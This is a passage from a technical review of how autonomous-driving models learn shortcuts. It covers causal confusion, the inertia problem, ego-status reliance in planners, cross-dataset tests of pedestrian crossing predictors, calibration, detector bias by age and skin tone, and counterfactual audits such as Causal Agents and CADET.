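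The steady speed would still count against a crossing in a real predictor with other inputs, although a separate emergency system may brake anyway. In log-odds, the speed contributes ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.39, which cancels the +1.39 from seeing a person step towards the road in the two-town example. If the two cues were independent in the recordings, a model that used both would put that person's chance of crossing at 50%. The correct figure is 80%, because the steady speed no longer carries any information about the pedestrian.

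The feedback can also work the other way. If the car slows for a speed bump, the predicted chance that a pedestrian will cross rises, the planner brakes harder, and the lower speed keeps the prediction high. The car and the pedestrian could end up waiting for each other.

A test on recordings, called an open-loop test, can't reveal either failure because the human driver's braking is already in the data, whatever the model predicts. In a closed-loop test, the model's output controls the car and so affects the model's next inputs. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical pattern as low error in open-loop training and poor performance in closed-loop use.

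### Causal confusion, from the brake light to the inertia problem

Researchers call it causal confusion when a model trained to imitate an expert relies on something that accompanied the expert's actions but did not cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives an image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but the first network learns to brake when the light is on, so on the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian. The car's own speed, like the brake light, reveals what the driver has just done.

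De Haan and colleagues supported the brake-light thought experiment with real experiments. They trained networks to imitate experts at simple control tasks and Atari games, and gave some of them the expert's previous action as an extra input. These networks needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than the other networks but scored lower when they played.

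De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the computer game GTA V. On recorded driving, a network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not (perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 0.83 against 0.99). But when the networks drove, the one with the history covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had about twice as many collisions, though these counts varied a lot. A developer who looked only at the recordings would have concluded that the extra input helped.

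Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* that driving networks can use the car's speed as a shortcut. They trained networks in CARLA, a driving simulator, to imitate a programmed driver from a camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction. When the programmed driver was stationary, for instance at a red light, it was nearly always still stationary a moment later. The networks learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so they stopped too often and had trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues named this the inertia problem.

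They counted a run as an inertia failure if the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose as they added training data. Most of the best driving results came from training on 10 hours of recordings, although they also tried 50 and 100. The theory of structural failure predicts this, because more recordings of the same kind also contain more stationary cars that stay stationary.

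As a partial remedy, Codevilla and colleagues kept speed as an input but also trained the network to estimate it from the image, so that the network would rely more on visual signs of motion. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, this raised the share of successful runs from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

Such remedies involve a trade-off, according to *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021), because a method that makes the car speed up to escape inertia can also make it hit something. Causal confusion may not be the only mechanism. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that every extra variable, such as speed or the last command, spreads the training data over more combinations. The car is then more likely to meet a combination that was rare in training.

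### Planning with the cameras blanked

On a standard test, end-to-end planners show the same dependence. Researchers often score planners on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving, by how closely the planned path matches the human driver's over the next three seconds. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained a small network that received no camera images. Its inputs were the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle (together called its ego status) and a driving command such as "turn left". They compared it with published planners, including VAD.

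| Planner and inputs | Average path error | Collision rate | Rate of crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank images and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD retrained without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| Small network, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

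The small network matched VAD on path error without any view of the road. Even continuing straight ahead at the current speed gave a lower path error than VAD did when it had no ego status as input. With blank images, VAD could no longer detect objects or map the road, but its path error rose by only 9 cm. Li and colleagues attribute much of this to the data, since 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where the current speed and direction nearly determine the car's path over the next three seconds.

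They describe VAD's planning as largely unaffected by blank images. That is true of the average path error, but the collision rate rose by nearly two thirds and the rate of crossing the road edge by half. The cameras therefore contributed to safety in a small share of scenes, which hardly affect an average taken over thousands of ordinary ones. A pedestrian stepping into the road would be another such scene, although none of these measures isolates pedestrians.

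In the same study, giving VAD half its true speed raised the path error from 0.37 m to 3.19 m. Any competent planner would produce a bad path if its speedometer were wrong by half, so this is much weaker evidence of a shortcut than the blank-image result, although the paper treats it as a sign of excessive dependence.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, still describe ego status as a shortcut in planners of this type. They blame designs that mix ego status into the camera features early, which lets the planner bypass the scene. They worry about a fast-moving car that must suddenly avoid an obstacle, when continuing as before could be fatal. Their design keeps ego status out of one branch of the network, uses it in another, and then combines the two.

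### Why designers keep speed as an input

Crossing predictors also still use the car's own speed. Azarmi and colleagues list thirteen published models, and twelve of them use it. TrajFusionNet (2025) forecasts the car's speed alongside the pedestrian's bounding box. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents ADAPT, which combines speed with bounding boxes, pose and four kinds of image. One component is meant to capture how the car's deceleration relates to the movement of the pedestrian's box. ADAPT has an AUC of 0.90 on PIE. Two recent models are too few to establish how common the practice now is.

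There is a good argument for keeping speed as an input, because pedestrians respond to approaching cars. A person who would wait for a car at 50 km/h may walk in front of one at 10 km/h, and a predictor without any information about speed can't distinguish the two situations. The argument is stronger for a planner, which has to start from the car's actual motion. Codevilla and colleagues supplied speed for this reason, and Li and colleagues also consider it sensible to combine ego status with perception.

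However, a planner needs to know how a pedestrian will respond if the car slows, and the recordings only show how often people crossed when a driver had slowed. In the invented example, 80% of people crossed in front of a slowing car. If slowing causes the whole difference between the two groups, 80% will also cross in front of a driverless car that slows. If the driver was only reacting to people who had already started to cross, slowing has no effect, and 50% will cross whatever the car does. The speed-only model has the same AUC on the recordings in both cases.

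To tell the cases apart, someone has to set the car's speed for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian and observe what the pedestrian does. De Haan and colleagues similarly point out that switching the brake light on or off by hand, and watching whether the expert brakes, would show that the light doesn't cause the braking. So the argument for using speed as an input is sound, but it doesn't justify learning the effect of speed from recordings in which a human driver was already reacting to the pedestrian.

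### How a shortcut can survive the test

Removing an input may have little effect because another input carries the same information. In the version of the two-town example where the step and the zebra always agree, a model retrained without the zebra loses no accuracy, even if the original model relied entirely on the zebra.

Other inputs can also reveal the car's speed. A pedestrian's box grows as the car approaches and grows more slowly when the car brakes, so a crossing predictor can infer some of the driver's behaviour without a speedometer. Planners that combine images from successive moments often use the car's motion to align them, so ego status can still affect the plan through the image-processing stage. When Li and colleagues removed ego status from VAD's final planning stage but left it in the image-processing stage, the path error was 0.72 m, compared with 1.25 m without ego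 status in either stage. Removing every input that reveals speed would isolate its effect better, but that could mean removing the boxes and the video too, which would leave very little to predict from.

A large drop in score can also mislead. Blanking an input gives the network data unlike anything in its training set, and shuffling can create impossible scenes, such as a standing pedestrian who keeps getting larger in the view from a stationary car. Some of the drop may come from these unfamiliar inputs. A small drop doesn't mean that a cue is unimportant to pedestrians, either. Body pose ranked last in the shuffling tests, but Azarmi and colleagues note that pose estimates are unreliable for distant or partly hidden people, so the models may have had little usable information about posture.

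These tests also change a whole input at once. The image crop around a pedestrian can contain a turned head, a pushchair and the edge of a zebra crossing, and shuffling the crop removes all three.

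## Tests on datasets from other places and cameras

In cross-dataset evaluation, researchers train a model on one dataset and test it, without further training, on another recorded in a different city with a different camera. Unlike removing an input, this also changes the street. It is the closest public equivalent to sending a finished system to a new city.

### Eleven crossing predictors away from home

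In *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022) trained each of eleven models on PIE, on JAAD's behaviour subset or on the complete JAAD dataset, and then tested it on all three. Each model received 16 video frames, though the simplest used only the last one. The most elaborate, such as PCPA, combined images, body pose and bounding boxes.

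The share of people who cross differs widely between these datasets. The study counted 512 crossers among 1,842 pedestrians in PIE (28%), 402 among 648 in JAAD's behaviour subset (62%) and 490 among 2,580 in complete JAAD (19%). York University reports 72% for the behaviour subset. To compensate, the researchers weighted the examples so that crossers and non-crossers counted equally in training.

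They left out the ego vehicle's speed because JAAD has no numerical speeds. The speedometer shortcut therefore can't explain their results, although how fast a pedestrian's bounding box grows still partly reflects the driver's braking.

Every model did worse when trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or vice versa. Some did worse than random guesses made in proportion to the class frequencies. The only transfer that worked well was from the full JAAD dataset to its behaviour subset, but this barely tests transfer because the full dataset contains the subset. Transfer from the subset to the full dataset went badly, presumably because the subset has few people standing or walking well away from the road.

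The ranking of the models changed too, and no model was clearly best across datasets. Two general video networks, C3D and I3D, did about as well as models designed for crossing prediction. A small lead on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a new design will be better on another street.

Gesnouin and colleagues plotted the scores of these single models. The scores in their table come from a different test, in which they trained three copies of each model, one per dataset, and averaged the copies' predictions. At least one copy had therefore trained on data from the same source as the test data.

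Even with that help, the scores were modest. AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.78 on PIE, from 0.51 to 0.63 on JAAD's behaviour subset and from 0.56 to 0.76 on complete JAAD. PCPA scored 0.69, 0.57 and 0.64 respectively. Gesnouin and colleagues consider this average the closest plausible approximation to real-world robustness, but it is too favourable an estimate for a new city, where none of the copies would have trained on local recordings.

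F1 scores are especially easy to misread here. The best F1 on JAAD's behaviour subset was 0.76, from TrouSPI-net, whose AUC was only 0.59. A program that always answered "will cross" would have an F1 of 0.77 if the test clips had the same share of crossings as the whole subset.

Several newer predictors still use the same two datasets, PIE and JAAD, mostly in the traditional way, with training and testing on one dataset. *TrajFusionNet+* reports scores for this setup and for models trained on PIE and JAAD combined. Combined training makes the examples more varied, but neither dataset can then test how the models perform on an unfamiliar one. Rahman and colleagues also evaluated ADAPT on PIE and JAAD.

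*ACIT* (2025) presents another predictor and splits JAAD's videos into 177 for training, 29 for validation and 117 for testing. On the behaviour subset, the predictor has an accuracy of 70% and an F1 of 0.79, the best among the methods the paper compares. But the paper's counts for the subset match York University's, and if the test videos have the same balance, always answering "will cross" would give an accuracy of 72% and an F1 of 0.84. A predictor may therefore have little skill on this subset even before it is tested on data from elsewhere.

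### Confidence on unfamiliar data

AUC measures only how well a model ranks pedestrians, so a model with a good AUC can still be far too sure of itself. A planner that has to weigh a 20% risk against a 60% risk also needs good calibration. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

A tester sorts all n predictions into bins by confidence, the probability that the model gives to the answer it chose. |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that were right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. ECE is the average gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

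The two-town example gives a simple case. In the new town, the model's predictions fall into two equal bins, one where the cues agree and one where they disagree:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.987| + 0.5 × |0.20 − 0.826| = 0.41

The ECE was zero in the training town. The maximum calibration error, which is the error in the worst bin, was 0.63 in the new town.

Two models with similar accuracy can differ a lot in calibration. In the three-copy test on complete JAAD, PCPA and the single-frame network ResNet had nearly equal AUCs (0.64 and 0.63) and F1 scores (0.38 and 0.37), but PCPA's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.12 and ResNet's was 0.04. ResNet's maximum calibration error was larger, at 0.44 against PCPA's 0.28, so despite its lower ECE, ResNet had at least one group of predictions where its confidence was badly wrong.

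Gesnouin and colleagues also tested whether pre-training helps. They trained I3D five times from random starting weights and five times from weights learned on Sports1M, a large collection of sports videos.

| I3D version | PIE: AUC / ECE | JAAD behaviour: AUC / ECE | Complete JAAD: AUC / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, trained on the test's own dataset | 0.55 / 0.205 | 0.50 / 0.184 | 0.69 / 0.111 |
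| Pre-trained, trained on the test's own dataset | 0.72 / 0.026 | 0.56 / 0.143 | 0.76 / 0.054 |
| Random start, average of three copies | 0.59 / 0.065 | 0.58 / 0.131 | 0.64 / 0.091 |
| Pre-trained, average of three copies | 0.64 / 0.053 | 0.62 / 0.080 | 0.73 / 0.097 |

Pre-training improved the AUC in all six comparisons. It also improved calibration on familiar data, very strongly on PIE. In the three-copy test, however, the calibration advantage was much smaller on PIE and disappeared on the complete JAAD dataset, although the study presents better calibration as a main benefit.

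Calibration adjustments made on familiar data were just as fragile. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by a constant that developers fit on held-out examples from the same dataset. It gave I3D the lowest average ECE of any version on familiar data, 0.042, but the second-highest in the three-copy test, 0.085. The version that held up best learned a range of plausible values for the weights in its last layer. Its average ECE fell from 0.070 on familiar data to 0.042 in the three-copy test, but developers choosing a method by its score on familiar data would have rejected it.

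### Detectors in another city

Detectors also lose accuracy when used in another city. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) compared detectors on Caltech, a dataset from Los Angeles, and CityPersons, a dataset from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. It mainly scored them on pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible.

A detector gives each box a confidence score, and accepting boxes with lower scores means fewer missed people but more false alarms. The study's miss rate is therefore an average over a range of settings, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. In the table, ALFNet, CSP and BGCNet are pedestrian detectors, and the two R-CNN models are general object detectors.

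| Detector | Caltech, trained there | Caltech, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons, trained there | CityPersons, trained on Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFNet | 6.1% | 17.8% | 12.0% | 47.3% |
| CSP | 5.0% | 12.1% | 11.0% | 43.7% |
| BGCNet | 4.1% | 10.2% | 8.8% | 41.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 9.7% | 11.8% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

When tested on Caltech, the specialised detectors missed more than twice as many people if they had trained on CityPersons instead of Caltech. Hasan and colleagues describe Cascade R-CNN's performance as comparable in the two cases, though its miss rate rose by about 40%. Every detector performed badly when trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons. Caltech's training images contain only 1,273 different people, compared with 19,238 in CityPersons.

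The study attributes the specialised detectors' losses partly to their designs, which engineers had tuned to the benchmarks, for example by fixing the proportions of the boxes. The best evidence is a comparison of one detector with and without such adjustments. With them, the miss rate on Caltech was lower after training on Caltech (8.7% against 12.2%) but higher after training on CityPersons (21.1% against 17.6%). However, the adjusted version still did better when trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons (46.9% against 52.4%), so over-tuning explains only some of the losses.

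Hasan and colleagues also found that a detector can do well in places it has never trained on. Cascade R-CNN missed 11.2% of pedestrians on CityPersons after training on that dataset, and 10.9% after training instead on EuroCity Persons, a much larger collection from 31 cities in 12 countries. When it trained first on a broad set of surveillance and street images and then on EuroCity Persons, it missed 9.7% on CityPersons and 2.5% on Caltech, compared with 4.1% for the best detector trained on Caltech. A follow-up study, *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), again found that general detectors usually transfer better than specialised ones.

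Varied training data therefore helped a great deal, at least between Western cities in daylight (the experiments left out EuroCity Persons' night images). Distant people, who appear small in images, were still hard to detect. Cascade R-CNN's overall miss rate on EuroCity Persons was 6.9% after training on that dataset and 17.4% after training on CityPersons. For pedestrians only 50 to 75 pixels tall, the miss rate rose from 12.6% to 40.5%. These detectors date from 2020 or earlier, so the miss rates are not estimates for a current car.

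### Which pedestrians detectors miss

A low average miss rate can hide a high one for a small group, and several studies have looked for such groups. The clearest result is for children. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) labelled the people in a standard set of urban photographs and examined 33 older detectors. The best 24 all missed children more often than adults, with miss rates about 1.4 times as high on average. Miss rates were also slightly higher for women, but the difference was not statistically significant.

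Only about 40 of the 589 people in the test were children, one person did all the labelling, and the photographs were not taken from cars. The significance test compared detectors with each other, so it doesn't show how much the result would change with a different group of children.

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight detectors on street images from vehicle cameras, which showed 591 children and 19,524 adults. On average, the detectors missed 46.6% of the children and 26.9% of the adults, and all eight did worse on children. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a revised version of the study, reports a gap of 20.1 percentage points. The gap hardly changed when the researchers randomly removed up to 80% of the adults, so the larger number of adults in the test images does not cause it.

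Children may be harder to detect because they are small, or because few of them appear in the training data. Li and colleagues favour the first explanation, since both children and missed pedestrians tended to have smaller bounding boxes. Comparing children with adults whose boxes are the same height would help to separate the two explanations. Under either one, a child has to be closer to the car than an adult before the detector finds them.

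Neither study could test whether detectors miss older adults more often, because both labelled people only as "child" or "adult". Li and colleagues note that an older person's age is hard to judge from a vehicle's camera.

Findings on skin tone conflict, in large part because of how researchers measured detection. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested eight detectors on images from BDD100K, an American driving dataset. They counted a detection only if the predicted box overlapped the true one enough, measuring overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. When the required overlap was 50%, average precision (a score that rewards finding people without false alarms) was 92.0% for lighter-skinned people and 91.4% for darker-skinned people. At 75%, the scores were 67.1% and 55.9%. The detectors found both groups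 about equally often but drew less exact boxes around darker-skinned people, which could still matter if a car uses the box's position to estimate distance.

The difference remained when Wilson and colleagues removed everyone who was partly hidden, so people being blocked from view by others did not explain it. However, their test set had only 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. They calculated that confirming a true gap of five percentage points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people.

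The first version of the study by Li and colleagues reported that detectors' miss rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people, and the study took its title from that result. Almost all of the difference came from two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of 31 and 28 points. The other six averaged about a quarter of a point. In the revised version, the overall gap is 0.4 points, and YOLOX and RetinaNet no longer have unusually large gaps. The detectors were ready-made, so the change presumably came from how the researchers ran or scored them. Li and colleagues required an overlap of 50% to count a detection, and their revised result agrees with what Wilson and colleagues found at that setting. However, the two studies are not independent, because both used BDD100K and the same skin-tone labels.

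*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used a different image collection, FACET, with equal numbers of images for each skin tone. Its detector had higher average recall (the share of people it found) for lighter-skinned people, but a second metric showed no significant difference.

Darkness makes detection worse for everyone. In the first version of Li and colleagues' study, the average miss rate rose from 22% by day to 42% at night for adults and from 44% to 68% for children. It was about 20% for both men and women by day, but 36.6% for men and 40.1% for women at night. Wilson and colleagues found higher precision for darker-skinned than for lighter-skinned people at night, the reverse of their daytime result, but their night images included only 15 darker-skinned people. Evidence on rain is similarly limited. In the revised study by Li and colleagues, every miss rate for children in rain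 is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the rain images included only about 20 children.

### What a drop in score can't separate

When a model trained in Toronto does badly in Kremenchuk, at least four things may have changed at once.

Gesnouin and colleagues note that the PIE and JAAD datasets differ in the size of pedestrians in the image, their position in the scene, the lighting and how often something hides them. These differences in appearance could make a model trained on one dataset fail on the other, even if people behaved identically in both.

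People in a new place may also behave differently, which is a concept shift. A model's errors look the same whether the model misread the person or the person followed a different custom, so testing for this shift requires measuring pedestrians' behavior directly, as in a comparison of Germany and Japan.

JAAD and PIE also differ in how they select and label people. JAAD concentrates on pedestrians who intend to cross, whereas PIE includes everyone close enough to the road, so "not crossing" covers different kinds of people in the two datasets. This matters more than the difference in the share of people who cross, because a change in that share alone (a pure label shift) would alter a model's F1 but not its AUC.

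Wilson and colleagues give an example of how labelling differs between detection datasets. In BDD100K, the box around a person often includes their umbrella or suitcase, while in MS COCO, a general photograph collection, it usually doesn't. On BDD100K's test images, a detector trained on MS COCO scored higher than one trained on BDD100K when the required overlap with the labelled box was 50% (56.9% against 45.4%), but lower when it was 75% (16.0% against 18.8%). The MS COCO detector was better at finding people but worse at matching BDD100K's boxes. An engineer who used only the score at 75% overlap would conclude that the detector had failed to adapt to the streets, but the labelling convention may be responsible for much of the shortfall.

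Small test sets make these results noisy. If JAAD's behaviour subset is split in the same proportions as *ACIT*'s videos, its test set has roughly 145 crossers and 90 non-crossers. By a standard formula, an AUC of 0.60 on that set has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, which covers nearly the whole range of the eleven models' scores in the three-copy test. A small training set can also lower a model's score by itself. To check for this, engineers can cut the larger dataset down to the size of the smaller one, retrain the model and measure how much its score falls with no change of city.

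## Controlled changes to a scene and their effect on the prediction

Moving a model to another city changes the light, the people and the labels all at once. A counterfactual test changes one factor in a scene, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the output changes as it should.

### One pedestrian and four changes

Suppose a woman stands at a kerb, half turned towards the road, while a car 50 m away approaches at 40 km/h. A model predicts a 30% chance that she will cross. A tester makes four changes to the scene, one at a time, and writes down what counts as a pass for each before running the model.

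| Change | Right response | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Her red coat becomes blue | None | Prediction stays between 28% and 32% |
| A parked car 80 m away disappears | None | Prediction stays between 28% and 32% |
| She turns to face the road | Higher chance of crossing | Prediction rises above 32% |
| The car is 20 m away, at the same speed | Lower chance of crossing | Prediction falls below 28% |

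The margin of two percentage points is invented. A tester can set a real one by measuring how much the prediction changes after irrelevant changes to the input, such as shifting the image by one pixel or starting the clip one frame later.

The rules for the turn and the shorter gap check only the direction of the response. At 20 m the car is less than two seconds away. Even if almost nobody would step out at that distance, a model that lowered its prediction from 30% to 27% would pass. To judge the size of a response, the tester needs measurements of real pedestrians.

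A model has to pass both the tests where its prediction should change and the tests where it should stay the same. A model that gave every pedestrian a 30% chance of crossing would pass the coat and parked-car tests perfectly, because its prediction never changes. So would a language-model driver that answers without using the image.

The tester also has to judge correctly which details of the scene are irrelevant. A dark coat makes the woman harder to see at dusk, so a detector that becomes less certain when she wears one has a real limitation but is not necessarily relying on a shortcut. A parked car is irrelevant when it is 80 m away, but it matters if it hides her from the approaching driver.

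Such a test can show what the model from the two-town example relies on, without needing a second town. For a person who steps towards the road near a zebra crossing, the model predicts a 98.7% chance of crossing. The prediction drops to 17.4% if the tester erases the zebra crossing, but only to 82.6% if the tester instead makes the person stand still. The model therefore responds more to the zebra crossing than to the person's movement. The test can't show whether this is a fault, because that depends on whether zebra crossings really make people cross in that town.

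### Deleting the road users that don't matter

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues at Google and Waymo ran tests of this kind on trajectory predictors in *Causal Agents* (2022). They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which describes each scene as a map and a list of tracked road users. They could delete a pedestrian by marking that person's track as missing, without editing any images.

The researchers first had five labellers watch each 20-second scene and mark every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver. They told the labellers to include doubtful cases, and counted a road user as causal if even one labeller had marked it. About 24% of the causal road users had only one vote. These broad criteria make it more likely that the remaining road users were irrelevant. Some may still have mattered, because the labellers ignored indirect influence. In a queue of five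 cars, for example, they would mark only the one directly ahead.

On average, only 13% of road users were causal, and the causal ones were 28 m from the recording car, compared with 49 m for all road users. Cyclists were the most likely to be causal and pedestrians the least, perhaps because so many pedestrians were on the pavement.

The researchers then deleted all the non-causal road users and compared the predictions of six models, built from three designs, before and after the deletion. Each model predicted six possible paths for the recording car. The researchers measured how much minADE (the error of the best path) changed in each scene, regardless of whether it rose or fell. The change averaged 0.07 to 0.23 m depending on the model, or 25 to 38% of the model's original minADE.

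That percentage includes both improvements and losses in accuracy. These largely cancelled out, so average minADE worsened by only 2 to 8%. In most scenes, minADE changed by 0.1 m or less, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and in some by as much as 8 m. In one scene with a large change, a model predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road after the irrelevant road users were removed.

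| Road users deleted | Average size of the change in minADE, six models | Scenes where minADE improved, MultiPath++ |
|---|---|---|
| All causal | 0.145 m | 42.7% |
| All non-causal | 0.131 m | 43.0% |
| Non-causal, as many as there were causal | 0.051 m | 49.6% |
| All stationary | 0.089 m | 51.0% |

The models distinguished between relevant and irrelevant road users to a considerable extent. When the researchers deleted equal numbers of each, deleting the relevant ones had nearly three times the effect. Without matching the numbers, deleting irrelevant road users had almost as much effect as deleting relevant ones, because there are far more irrelevant ones to delete.

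Deleting 87% of the road users also leaves an unusually empty scene, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Roelofs and colleagues give this as one possible reason for the changed predictions. They also suggest that the models learned chance associations, or used other vehicles to infer the road's path instead of using the map. To test for chance associations, they kept training one model long after its accuracy on new scenes had stopped improving, and it became more sensitive to the deletions. In one scene, emptying the road made the overtrained model predict a slower speed.

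### Why deleting a cause can improve the score

Removing the causal road users improved MultiPath++'s score in 42.7% of scenes, which Roelofs and colleagues found counter-intuitive. Part of the explanation is probably that the score, minADE, compares each prediction with the path the driver took when those road users were present. Nobody knows what the driver would have done without them, so a better score doesn't mean a better prediction.

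Small random shifts in the predicted paths would bring them closer to the recorded path about half the time. The 49.6% and 51.0% in the table fit that pattern, and 42.7% is not far below half. The labels may add to the effect, because labellers marked anyone who mattered at any point in 20 seconds, while each test example covers only 9.1 seconds. Some "causal" road users may therefore have had no influence during the part that the model had to predict.

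A useful test of deleted causes therefore needs a pass rule that doesn't depend on the recording. If a pedestrian is blocking the lane and the tester removes them, the planned speed should rise or stay the same. Roelofs and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't use the recording, between the paths predicted before and after a deletion. They laid both sets of paths on a grid of half-metre squares and divided the number of squares that both sets touched by the number that either touched. This measures how much the output changed, but it doesn't show whether the change was right.

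### More data and random deletions in training

More training data made the models less sensitive to irrelevant road users. With 10% of the training scenes, MultiPath++ had a minADE of 1.22 m, and deleting the non-causal road users changed it by 37%. With all the scenes, the minADE was 0.90 m, and the same deletion changed it by 25%.

The inertia problem, by contrast, got worse with more data. A likely reason for the difference is that extra scenes weaken chance associations, such as one between a turn and the number of cars in a distant car park, but not a correlation that is present in all the recordings.

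Randomly deleting road users during training also helped, but the benefit depended on which ones the researchers deleted. Deleting each surrounding road user with a probability of 10% reduced the average change in the prediction from 0.226 to 0.209 m but raised the prediction error (minADE) from 0.90 to 0.95 m. Deleting only stationary ones reduced the change to 0.183 m and lowered minADE to 0.82 m. Stationary road users are less likely to matter, so the model probably lost less useful information.

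The researchers also used the human labels to delete only non-causal road users. This reduced minADE from 0.395 to 0.373 m and the average change from 0.150 to 0.138 m. As a share of minADE, however, the average change fell only from 38% to 37%, a small improvement given that five people labeled each scene.

All these results concern predictions of the recording car's path. The cameras and lidar were on that car, so the labellers judged what would influence its driver. Pedestrians appear in the test only as possible influences on the driver, so the study doesn't show whether a model relies on the wrong things when it predicts where a pedestrian will go. A version for pedestrians would need labels for what influences each person, including things the car's sensors might not detect.

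### An audit that uses physics to judge relevance

Labelling every scene by hand is expensive, so *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to use geometry instead of human labels. Its audit works on planners that keep a separate internal record for each detected object. It blanks one record at a time, reruns the planning stage and measures how far the planned path moves. That distance, scaled so that the most influential object in a scene scores 1, is the object's influence.

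Influence alone can't separate a hazard from a shortcut, because the planner responds strongly to both. The audit therefore adds a physics score:

physics score = detection confidence × max(path overlap, urgency) × class weight

Path overlap measures how far the object, or its short-term projected movement, lies within the strip of road that the car will use. Urgency rises as the time to a collision gets shorter. The class weight gives more importance to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The two scores are then combined:

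suspicion = influence × (1 − physics score)

The audit flags an object when its suspicion exceeds 0.5. It never flags one with a physics score of 0.6 or more. (A further factor raises suspicion when an object's influence varies between, say, sun and rain, but it played no part in the main test.)

The main test used 400 synthetic scenes and a simple planner that the researchers wrote. The planner braked for real hazards, but it also had two planted shortcuts that made it brake for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards in sunny scenes. On average, mailboxes had an influence of 0.84 and a physics score of 0.06, which gives a suspicion of 0.79. Pedestrians had almost as much influence, at 0.74, but their average physics score of 0.82 kept their suspicion low.

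| What the audit flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Any influential object | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Any physically irrelevant object | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Influential objects of a type whose influence varies with conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Influential but physically irrelevant objects | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Precision is the share of flagged objects that were shortcuts, and recall is the share of shortcuts that the audit flagged. Flagging every influential object also flags the hazards, and flagging every irrelevant object also flags the many trees that the planner ignores. Flagging only objects that are both influential and irrelevant stayed accurate when the researchers added noise to the objects' positions and speeds.

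The same study shows why a stability test needs to be paired with a response test. Guo and colleagues inserted a new irrelevant object into each scene and scored how little the plan moved, with 1 meaning no movement. The planner scored 0.82. Hiding every influential object from the planner raised the score to 0.97, but the share of cases in which it responded correctly to a changed hazard fell from 69% to 17%. Hiding only the objects that the full audit flagged also raised the score to 0.97, and correct responses stayed at 69%.

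Engineers can test a planner's stability by deleting the objects with low physics scores and checking whether the plan changes. This test is uninformative if the repair has already hidden those objects from the planner, because deleting them again has no effect and the planner gets a perfect score whether or not the physics scores were right. Inserting a new object avoids this problem.

The precision of 0.95 comes only from synthetic scenes, which contain no camera images. The shortcuts planted in them are mostly stationary objects beside the road, the same kind of object that the physics score marks as irrelevant. The audit could perform much worse on other kinds of shortcuts.

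A pedestrian who has not yet moved is a difficult case for the physics score. In the synthetic scenes, a stationary object inserted more than 3.5 m to the side scores zero. The formula would also give zero to a woman standing still at the edge of a wide road, whatever her class weight, because that weight only multiplies the other terms. If the planner slowed because she had turned to face the road, the audit could flag sensible caution as a shortcut.

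The study examined SparseDrive, a published end-to-end planner, on 81 frames of real driving data from nuScenes. Objects with high physics scores had about 9.5 times as much influence as those with low scores, which suggests that the planner mostly responds to relevant objects. The most influential irrelevant object in each frame moved the plan about as much as an average relevant one (0.048 against 0.046), but comparing the maximum of a large group with an average makes the problem look worse than a like-for-like comparison would.

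Hiding the flagged objects increased the average path error from 0.89 to 0.96 m. Guo and colleagues take this small change as evidence that path error can't detect reliance on shortcuts. But the error would have changed in the same way if the flagged objects had been slightly useful. Real frames have no labels for which objects are irrelevant, so the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

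### Adding a pedestrian to a photograph

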